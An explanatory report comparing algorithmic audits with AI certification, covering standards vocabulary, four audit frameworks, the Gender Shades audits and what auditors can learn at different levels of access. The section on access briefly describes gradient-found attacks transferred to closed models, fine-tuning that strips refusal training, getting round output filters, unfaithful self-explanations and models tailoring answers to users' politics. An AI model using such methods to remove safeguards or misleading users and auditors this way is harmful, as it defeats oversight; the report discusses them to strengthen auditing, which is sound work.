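# Algorithmic audits and AI certification: what each examines, what each can assure, and the gap between them

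## What is an algorithmic audit, and how does it differ from certification?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system, or of the organisation behind it, that ends in reported findings. Journalists, academics, regulators and commercial firms have audited systems ranging from hotel-ranking sites to face recognition. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but many audits never lead to one. Someone who knows only that a piece of software has been audited doesn't know who audited it, what they examined or whether there was anything to pass or fail.

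The vocabulary of certification developed around manufactured goods. Its reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000 from the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The standard defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. This includes testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation, and the differences between them are easiest to see on a single product.

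### One hiring tool

A software company, the vendor, might sell employers a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant and recommends the highest scorers for interview. In an audit of the program, the vendor would be the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines.

A test measures one or more characteristics of the program by a set procedure. An engineer might run 10,000 old applications through it and find that it recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The test produces only those two figures and does not determine whether a gap of six percentage points is acceptable.

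For an internal audit, the vendor's own staff would gather test results of this kind, read the design documents, question the developers and write a report for management. Such a report can get a fault fixed before the product goes on sale, but it does less to persuade outsiders. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), this is because organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely share the results. Hiring a consultant does not necessarily help, because ISO/IEC still classes the work as the company's own if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

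People outside the organisation conduct an external audit, with or without the organisation's consent. The auditor might be a regulator, a university group, a newspaper, or a firm that the vendor pays under rules that protect the firm's independence. The audit again produces a report, but this one is written for readers outside the company. It might record that the program recommends women less often than men, and that nobody at the vendor has the authority to hold back a release because of it.

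A certificate is a different sort of document. ISO/IEC defines certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object fulfils specified requirements. A third party is someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. For the hiring tool, the certifier would review the evidence, decide, and state that a particular version of the program meets a named list of requirements for a particular use. The same statement from the vendor about its own product would be called a "declaration". The rules of a certification scheme normally provide for repeated checks (surveillance) after the certificate is issued and allow the issuer to withdraw it. ISO/IEC adds that the statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

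In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier itself is competent, impartial and consistent in a given kind of work. The resulting document does not mention the hiring tool. A vendor can hold a certificate from an accredited certifier, but under these definitions its software cannot itself be "accredited".

People who write about AI do not use these terms consistently. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses "second-party audit" for one that a company commissions from a separate organisation. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a second party is someone with a user's interest, such as an employer who inspects the hiring tool before buying it. The word "audit" is used even more loosely. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observes that researchers commonly apply it to any empirical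 study of an algorithm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system, which excludes most journalism. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) warns that without a shared meaning or common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have had its system audited.

### Exploring a system and checking it against requirements

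*Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes risk audits, which are open-ended examinations of what a system does, from compliance audits, which compare a system with predefined standards. What people mean by "audit" also tends to depend on their profession. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), regulators usually mean a check on legal duties, while researchers usually mean a search for bias.

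Exploration can reveal a harm that nobody has written a rule for. In a hypothetical hiring example from Lam and colleagues, the software spreads candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor asked only to compare recommendation rates could miss this harm, because it arises from the screen layout and the recruiters' habits as much as from the scores.

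A compliance audit needs audit criteria, the stated requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Lam and colleagues say an auditor must be able to verify or observe whether each criterion is met, and each must be precise enough for an unambiguous opinion. Together, the criteria must settle whether the system complies. "The tool shall be fair" is too vague to qualify. Several of their criteria for hiring software concern management. The auditee must have someone accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes, define that person's duties clearly, and show that the person has carried them out. A more detailed criterion requires the accountable person to have real influence over changes to the product. An auditor can read the relevant charter, interview the person and answer yes or no.

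Only an audit of this second sort can support a certificate, because a certificate states that the object fulfils certain requirements. An exploratory audit starts without any, so even if it is thorough and its findings are reassuring, it has no requirements against which to certify the hiring tool. ISO/IEC is stricter still. It expects the requirements to exist before an audit begins, so open-ended exploration does not count as an audit under its definition. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), states that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer "only advice". The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together through the DRCF.

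Certification requires someone to write the requirements first, which is hard for a quality like fairness. In *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 specialists about what a fairness certificate for language software, including recruitment tools, should cover, and derived six main criteria and 18 sub-criteria. The interviewees disagreed about what fairness was. Some defined it as equal rates of favourable outcomes between groups once certain legitimate factors are held constant. Others wanted the system to give a person the same result it would give if that person belonged to a different group. A program can meet one definition and fail the other, so a fairness certificate means little unless the reader knows which definition the certifier used.

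General-purpose AI makes the problem worse. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) argues that compliance audits are poorly suited to such systems because these audits depend on a comprehensive set of standards. It proposes open-ended audits of the developer and the underlying model, with more of the compliance checking done on the applications that other companies build with the model. A hiring tool counts as an application. Its use and the ways it can do harm are known, so its requirements are easier to write, though still not easy.

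### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants grade their conclusions by level of assurance, or how much confidence a reader should have in them, because two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different amounts of evidence. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and then reports having found nothing to suggest a breach. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state positively that the auditee meets the criteria.

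In a limited engagement for the hiring tool, the auditor might only read the vendor's own bias test and question the people who ran it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also trace the test data to its source and watch the vendor's staff repeat the calculation, a form of verification that Lam and colleagues describe. They also list the level of assurance among the items an audit report can state, and without it a reader cannot tell a quick review from a thorough one.

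Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty. The DRCF points out that knowing a system's output in all circumstances would require testing every possible input, which nobody can do for a real product. Some algorithms also adapt to how people or other algorithms respond to them, and an isolated test will not reproduce that adaptation.

### Two ancestries

Algorithmic audits descend partly from field experiments on discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, relying on persuasion because they had no civil rights statutes to enforce. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which people looked for homes and recorded how landlords and agents treated them. Researchers later began using invented correspondence. In the best-known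 case, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, sending four CVs to each employer, and found that CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a call back. (Vecchione and colleagues say Black applicants were 50% less likely to get one, but the correct figure is about a third.) Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, then proposed using the method on internet platforms. Their opening example was Sabre, the flight reservation computer that American Airlines built and then biased towards its own flights, as the airline's president openly told Congress. They noted a large difference from the housing studies, which had estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of a platform would usually target one company's algorithm.

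Algorithmic auditing also grew out of financial auditing. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a way to hold professional managers accountable for money they could not watch themselves. The first public accountancy bodies formed soon after and certified independent auditors. For over a century, auditors mainly checked past transactions against a fixed baseline. From the 1980s they also began to assess how companies managed risk and to advise them on it. The sociologist Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* Mökander draws on, called auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. The large accounting firms now also sell audits of AI systems, and Lam and colleagues modelled their procedure for auditing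 hiring software on financial audits.

The two traditions have different aims. A research group that sends invented CVs through a hiring tool is looking for an injustice to expose, and finding none does not show that the tool is fair. An auditor in the accounting tradition aims to reassure people who must rely on the auditee, and needs a standard to judge the auditee against. Certification is much closer to the accounting tradition and shares its weakness, which is that the reassurance is worth having only if the checks were genuine.

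### Why governments turn to audits

The developer of a system nearly always knows more about it than the regulator does. The DRCF treats this as the basic reason for auditing, because someone with specialist knowledge can examine the system and tell others what they could not have found out themselves. Regulators can do some of this directly, as the UK's competition authority did when it used digital mystery shoppers to study price comparison sites. But no regulator has the staff to inspect every hiring tool and recommendation engine on the market, and outside auditors can examine far more of them.

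A regulator that hands part of the checking to a third party gives up some control over how it is done, and the DRCF considers this a weaker form of regulation than direct inspection. It suggests that third-party audits may work better as an addition to a regulator's own assessments than as a substitute for them. Other proposals give private auditors a larger role. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, cites a call by Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private bodies and require AI developers to have those bodies verify their compliance. Governments would then have to assess the auditors, which is a smaller task than assessing every system but not obviously an easier one.

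## Which frameworks tell an auditor what to examine, and what does each leave out?

An audit framework is a written procedure for deciding what to examine, such as a software system's training data, its test results, customer complaints or the minutes of the meeting that approved its launch. Four frameworks show how much that choice can vary. A team mostly at Google wrote one for a company's own staff, and a group of academics wrote one for outsiders who examine language models. A firm that sells compliance audits wrote one for checking a system against a law, and five national audit offices wrote one for government bodies.

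### An internal audit before launch

Outside auditors usually arrive after a product has affected people, and often they can see only its outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes an audit that employees carry out during development, with access to the data, the model and the engineers. The paper calls this work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and the audit can end in a decision to abandon the product. The paper illustrates the audit's five stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and one who wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

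In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should respect, with little examination of the software itself. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of the company's AI principles. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes whom the system might harm and how badly.

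In the next stage, mapping, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who is involved in the product, interview the engineers and write up what they learn. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and ranking them for testing. The photo booth could fail for customers who express pleasure differently, including some autistic people. The stakes are much higher for the abuse tool, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

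In artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that should have been produced during development. These include a model card, which describes how the engineers built the model and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the data's origin and contents. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it. The photo booth's datasheet would show that about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or younger, which suggests testing how well the model works on older faces.

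During testing, the auditors choose inputs to try to provoke the failures on their list. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that rates each danger high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a summary report. They also compile a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, with enough documentation for someone to reconstruct the main decisions later. The photo booth's developers might retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers opt in, while the consultancy might cancel the abuse tool.

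The criteria are the weak point, because they are the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, and use them only because more formal standards don't exist. A company with undemanding principles could presumably pass its own audit easily. The paper also raises the question of how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups, but doesn't answer it beyond noting that safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate. It also doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. The auditors work for the same company as the people they examine, and Raji and colleagues warn that audits can turn into reputation management.

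Internal auditors have since begun to develop their own tools. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has an AI Auditing Framework, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* describes new accompanying questionnaires for management, risk managers, the audit committee and the board.

### Three audits for one language model

Raji and colleagues assume that auditors work inside the company that develops the product. With a large language model, one company usually trains the model and many others build products on it, so no internal team can see everything. *Auditing large language models* divides the work into three types of audit by outsiders: audits of the provider (the company that trains the model), the model itself, and each application built on it.

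The governance audit examines the provider's organisation. The auditors judge whether its management procedures can detect the risks specific to language models. They also compile a dated record of how the model was developed and identify who is responsible for what if something goes wrong. They need access to premises, documents and staff. The provider's directors receive the full report, which usually stays private, though regulators and companies that build on the model may get extracts.

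The model audit takes place after initial training and before release. The auditors do not yet know how customers will use the model, so they examine characteristics that matter across many uses. The paper suggests at least four: performance, robustness to unexpected input, information security and truthfulness. To assess information security, an auditor can measure how far the model has memorised rare passages of its training data. To assess truthfulness, an auditor can use TruthfulQA, which gives a percentage score based on 817 questions in 38 subject areas. A high score would not show that the model is truthful in a specialised field. The paper also warns that standard performance tests quickly become too easy for new models. The tests it names all date from before 2023, so an auditor today would need newer ones.

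An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, auditors check that the product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the model's provider intended. In the impact audit, they set the stated purpose aside and study how the product's outputs affect users, social groups and the environment, before and after launch. Discrimination is examined mainly in the impact audit, because what counts as unjust depends on the context and jurisdiction, and an auditor can say little about it from the model alone.

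The three audits are meant to inform one another. If the model auditor finds that the model handles some kinds of text badly, the application auditor checks whether the product built on it accounts for that weakness. Logs from the application then go back to the provider, which should use them to revise the model and its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the provider has a procedure for doing so. This depends on the provider and its customers sharing information that they may have commercial reasons to withhold.

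*Auditing large language models* leaves open who should do the auditing. It also excludes governance audits of the companies that build applications, on the grounds that these companies are too numerous and scattered. A badly run company could therefore build on a well-run provider's model and avoid the audit that examines management most closely. The paper requires a company to redesign or withdraw an application whose impact is unacceptable, but leaves it to case-by-case judgement which impacts are unacceptable.

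### From a law to a list of criteria

The "criterion audit" of Lam and colleagues starts from a law or standard, which the auditor turns into checkable conditions. Their worked example is New York City's law on hiring software. The law explicitly requires only a comparison of outcomes between groups, but they derived 14 main criteria from it. Eight concern the comparison, three the management of bias risks and three the company's own risk assessment. One of the first eight requires the company to define the favourable outcome it is counting, since counting interviews and counting job offers may give different results. They added the other six because an auditor cannot vouch for a calculation without knowing how carefully the company did it.

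Once the criteria are set, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews, and the auditee submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a provisional opinion and then checks whether the evidence is genuine, for instance by examining official communication logs. The published report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also state whether the assurance is limited or reasonable. The procedure ends with a certificate that records a pass or a fail, although in ISO/IEC's terminology only a pass could be called a certificate.

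Lam and colleagues recommend a version in which the auditee runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. They argue that an auditor who did the testing would be judging their own work, but concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. An auditor who relies on the auditee's evidence is less likely to find a fault that the auditee never looked for.

A criterion audit also has the faults of the law it is based on. If the law is too broad, almost any company can comply, and if it is too narrow, the audit becomes a box-ticking exercise. The result can also be hard to interpret. Financial auditors choose among four defined opinions, one of which is a formal refusal to give an opinion. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, so a "pass" may mean different things in different reports. The paper discloses that everyone who wrote it works for a business that has sold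 audits of this kind since 2022. They have practical experience that most writers on the subject lack, but also a commercial interest in the method.

### Questions from government auditors

The supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which audit government spending and programmes, published a joint guide to auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, the guide draws on earlier audits of software projects, pilot audits of machine learning, and research. It lists risks and suggested checks, and includes a tool for generating questionnaires.

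Many of the checks need little technical knowledge. Beckstrom's summary from the Norwegian office, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants have left. Other checks require someone who can read code. An auditor might try to reproduce the developers' results, compare their model with alternatives, or check that they did not test it on its training data. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO), in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, says auditors should look at both the management and the code because developers often concentrate on a numerical score and neglect the law and fairness, and the officials who will use the model may never explain their needs to the developers.

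The National Audit Office of Norway combined the guide with a Dutch framework and applied the resulting questions to four government systems, including one that helps the tax authority inspect deductions and one that classifies cells for cancer diagnosis. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* has auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and convert the total for each ethical principle into a percentage. One of the six questions on equal treatment is whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A system rated low on that question and high on the other five would score 83% for equal treatment. The auditors treat the percentage as an "activity level" rather than a mark out of 100, and accept that a low or medium rating may be enough for some systems. The office's report, *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*, mainly criticises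 the ministry in charge of digitalisation for doing too little to help agencies adopt AI responsibly. It also concludes that agencies observed the ethical principles to varying degrees.

### The four frameworks compared

| | Internal audit | Three-layer approach | Criterion audit | Audit offices' guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | One product and the process of building it | The provider, its language model and the applications | One system and how the auditee manages it | A public body's system and the project around it |
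| Stage of the life cycle | Development, before launch | Training to everyday use | Whenever the law requires an audit | Planning to everyday use |
| Source of criteria | The company's own principles | Laws, ethical principles, benchmarks and the provider's intended uses | A law or standard | Laws, ethical principles and good project management |
| Who audits | The company's staff | Independent outsiders, otherwise unspecified | An independent auditor, whom the auditee may pay | A national audit office |
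| Access needed | Staff, documents, data and model | Everything at the provider, the model and its data, but often only outputs for applications | Documents, interviews and demonstrations | Staff, documents and code |
| Form of result | Internal report and plan of repairs | Mostly private report on the provider, report on the model's limits, public summary for applications | Public opinion on each criterion, then a pass or fail | Audit findings, with percentage scores in Norway |

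### One credit-scoring model, examined four ways

Banks use credit-scoring models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Girardi (2025), who works at the bank UniCredit, writes that machine learning makes credit-risk models more accurate but harder to explain. This raises the risk of weak controls, which can lead to losses, misreported information, discrimination against borrowers and breaches of EU rules.

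Suppose a state-owned bank uses a model of this kind, and a language model bought from another company extracts the input data from applicants' bank statements. A law requires the bank to publish its approval rates for men and women and have an independent auditor confirm them, but doesn't limit the difference between the rates. All four frameworks could apply to this bank, whose system has several faults.

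The bank's developers tested the scoring model partly on records they had used to train it, so its reported accuracy is too high. Government auditors who follow the guide would look for this. The bank's internal auditors would probably find it too, if the datasheet and test records are complete. A criterion auditor would have little reason to look, because the law concerns approval rates. An application auditor who sees only inputs and outputs might notice that the model is less accurate than the bank claims, without learning why.

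The language model misreads statements in a minority language, so the bank turns down some reliable applicants. The three-layer approach suits this fault best if the model audit covered that language. The application auditor would then know about the weakness and ask what the bank had done about it. The bank's internal auditors have no right to inspect the supplier, but they could still find the fault by feeding in their own statements if somebody had listed the language as a possible failure. Government auditors using the Norwegian questions would ask whether the bank had obtained performance figures from the supplier, but those figures might not be broken down by language.

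A year after launch, interest rates rise and the scores no longer predict who will repay. The internal audit is over by then because all five of its stages come before launch, although Raji and colleagues recommend continuing to test products afterward. An application auditor who monitors the outputs should see that the predictions have worsened. A government auditor would ask whether the bank monitors and retrains the model, and so could discover that it doesn't before the predictions worsen.

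Nobody at the bank has the authority to suspend the model. If the criterion auditor had added management criteria like those for New York, this fault would be among the easiest to find. The government auditors would also find it by asking about roles and responsibilities, and the internal auditors might notice it while mapping who does what. In the three-layer approach, the governance audit covers only the language model's provider. The application auditor would check that the bank had some procedure for handling failures, but would not examine the bank's management as a whole.

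The approval rates are harder to judge. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 750 of the men and 500 of the women would repay. The model approves 80% of those who would repay in each group and nobody else, so it approves 600 men and 400 women. The criterion auditor confirms approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the bank passes, because the law only requires it to publish accurate figures. The Norwegian auditors use measures based on mistakes, such as how many women a system wrongly selects for inspection compared with men. Here they would find that the bank wrongly rejects 20% of those who would repay in each group, and might see no unequal treatment. In practice they would struggle to measure this, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

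### Affected people and thresholds

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the frameworks to cover more of a system's life cycle. Brand and Hoffmann (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, identify a gap in existing audit processes and propose a method for public auditors that covers the whole life cycle, with generative AI in mind. The NAO's *AI auditing tool*, produced with help from five other audit offices, including Brazil's, has separate headings for evaluation before launch, control of later changes and monitoring in live use. Some recent audits examine no particular system, so they can miss a faulty model. In March 2026, the national audit institutions of Israel and eleven European countries finished a parallel audit of how well prepared governments were for AI, according to SAI Israel (2026), which coordinated it.

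The people affected by a system still have a small part in these frameworks. Raji and colleagues want members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, but the interviews in their mapping stage are with people close to the development process. The Norwegian questions include whether users helped to develop the system and whether people can contest an automated decision, but the agency answers them. Of the four frameworks, the three-layer approach gives affected people the largest part, because its impact audits can include interviews with users about their experience. But *Auditing large language models* concedes that indirect effects are difficult to trace. For example, if the bank turns down a reliable applicant who then borrows elsewhere at a very high interest rate, the bank's records won't show the harm.

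The European Data Protection Board's (2024) checklist for auditing machine learning treats the decision and its effects as a separate stage from training the algorithm and running it, and notes that different organisations may be responsible for each stage. Auditors are meant to inspect a system as an organisation actually uses it. At the bank, they might find that loan officers treat the score as final when the developers meant it as advice, a fault they would miss if they examined only the model and its documentation.

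The frameworks are weakest on thresholds. None of the four gives a figure for judging whether a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates is too large. This is partly deliberate, since an acceptable gap for a photo booth may be intolerable for a loan, and Lam and colleagues expect the law to supply the figure. If it doesn't, the auditor can confirm the gap but can't say whether the bank has failed.

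## What can an auditor establish with different kinds of access?

Even if a law set an exact limit on the gap in approval rates, an auditor would still need a way to measure the gap. A newspaper can usually only use a product as any customer would, while an inspector with legal powers might get the model itself, its training records and interviews with the engineers. As a result, they could defend very different claims about the same system.

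### Auditing without the company's consent

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an internet platform, most of which need no help from the company. The exception is the code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm itself. Companies rarely hand over their code unless a law compels them, and Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading it would help much. Discrimination usually comes from the code and the data together, rather than from a line of code that rejects applicants by race, so someone has to run the program to see it. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. Reddit kept one piece secret because spammers would have exploited it.

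In a user survey, an auditor asks people what they searched for and what the platform showed them, or collects this automatically through a browser add-on. The survey might reveal that poorer users get worse search results, but it can't easily show why, since those users may also search for different things. People also misremember, and according to Sandvig and colleagues, as many as half the answers in some surveys didn't match what people actually did.

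In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film categories in Netflix's recommendation system. Scraping is good for describing what a platform makes publicly available. But the researcher doesn't vary who is asking, so the results can't show that the platform treats one kind of person worse than another.

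A sock puppet audit can show this, because the researcher writes software that poses as users. If two fake accounts behave identically and differ only in their stated sex, but the platform treats them differently, sex is the likely cause. This is the closest equivalent to sending out invented CVs. It also lets researchers study subjects that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status. However, the researcher feeds false information into the platform, and enough of it might alter the algorithm under study.

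The fifth design replaces the fake accounts with real people, either volunteers or workers hired through an online marketplace. For example, people in many countries could run the same search and send in what they saw. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because US computer crime law in 2014 seemed to forbid using a program that posed as a person, but probably didn't forbid paying people to do the same tasks.

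The Ada Lovelace Institute later adapted these designs for regulators and added an audit through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs exchange data with a service. By 2021, when Bandy reviewed the field in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, audits had exposed distorted search results and discriminatory advertising. Bandy thought researchers should make more use of some methods, including code audits.

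Several of these designs involve deception, which Sandvig and colleagues think only an important question can justify. They give the example of a Columbia business school professor who studied customer service in 2001 by writing to New York restaurants with an invented story of food poisoning, and was sued by the owners of two dozen restaurants.

### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit of AI, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned faces dominated the usual test sets, so a product could score well overall and still fail often on darker-skinned women. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru instead collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by sex and skin tone. They ran the photographs through products from Microsoft,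 IBM and the Chinese company Face++, using the same APIs as paying customers.

All three products had error rates of 0.8% or less for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Queries alone could establish these differences but not what caused them, though unbalanced training data was an obvious possible cause.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified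 any of the lighter-skinned men.

This suggests that public criticism prompted the repairs, but it doesn't prove it, because there were only five companies and the ones audited first weren't chosen at random. A company could also have improved its product mainly on photographs like those in the test.

The audit seems to have changed official testing too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had regularly tested face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it measured them in 2019, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Those tests concerned matching a face to an identity, so they extended the audit's finding to a different task, which has more serious consequences because the police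 use it.

Raji, Xu and colleagues also describe how a company can exploit the reputation of an outside audit. Clearview AI advertised its face recognition as 100% accurate for every demographic group, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The main complaint against Clearview was about how it had obtained its photographs and had little to do with accuracy.

### What queries miss

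An auditor with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have more access than this, even when customers will only ever have black-box access to the product.

Auditors who rely on queries can't test every possible input, so they must guess which inputs matter. Some failures occur only with inputs that hardly anyone would think of, including strings of text that look like gibberish. These auditors also find it hard to examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to give dangerous instructions, they can't tell whether the model is safe or whether a filter is catching its answers. The difference matters if somebody later steals the model or gets round the filter. Asking the model to explain itself is not much help,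 because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer.

With white-box access, the auditor can run the model and inspect it without restriction, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input). The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. The auditor can then search for failures by changing the input step by step in the direction the gradient indicates, instead of guessing. This works best on images because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found approximations that work for text. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, came from people who computed them on a model with public weights and then tried them on the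 closed models. An outsider without white-box access can therefore get some of its benefit, though less reliably.

White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models may still be able to carry them out. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of this protection. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out what it would do if someone else fine-tuned it the same way.

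An auditor who can only query a model will find it hardest to show that a problem is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can look for examples by chatting with it, but finding none is only weak evidence that it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. A more powerful classifier might succeed where the first one failed.

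"Outside-the-box access" means access to everything that surrounds the model, such as documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The documents might show that the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one narrow group, which would tell the auditor what kind of bias to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether the developer knew about a fault and what it did next, which querying the model cannot reveal. Help from the developer's engineers also saves time, because an auditor might otherwise spend weeks working out settings the engineers already know.

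### Matching the access to the claim

Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to query the finished model. Other material, such as training data, gives clues about how the model will behave, but models trained on the same data can differ greatly in accuracy and fairness because the result also depends on many other choices. An auditor who has read every document but never run the model can't determine whether it complies with a rule about its outputs.

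The clues can still be valuable. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it. When the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation system without the weights, readers learned that about half of a typical feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but they couldn't work out which posts a given person would see.

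| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which groups or subjects are missing, and whether the data contains illegal material | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer told the system to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
| Structure without weights | What information goes in, and how the parts fit together | Whether the outputs comply with a rule |
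| Queries to the finished model | How often it fails, or treats groups differently, on the inputs tried | Causes, intentions and failures on untried inputs |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Hidden failures and abilities, and some of their causes | What the developer knew and intended |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer found a problem and acted on it | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

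Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem, because they don't consider queries sufficient for every purpose and the two groups are mostly thinking of different claims. To check whether a hiring tool recommends men and women at similar rates, an auditor needs queries and a realistic set of applicants, and the weights would add little. But queries are a poor tool for checking that a model has no hidden ability to help make a weapon. Cen and Alur also favor queries where possible because one procedure can serve many products, keeps working when a developer changes the model's internal design, and takes less expertise to run. A regulator with hundreds of hiring tools to check might reasonably care more about these advantages than about the depth of each examination.

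### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper access could expose their trade secrets or let a dangerous model leak. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously. The law often supports developers. California's privacy statute, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments.

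Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard, the first of which is technical. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends programs that can compute gradients or fine-tune the model but cannot copy the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real ones.

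The second safeguard is to bring auditors to the developer's premises and give them full access in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. The third is a set of legal protections taken from financial auditing, where contracts make auditors liable for breaches of confidentiality and the law forbids certain conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to about the level a developer already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

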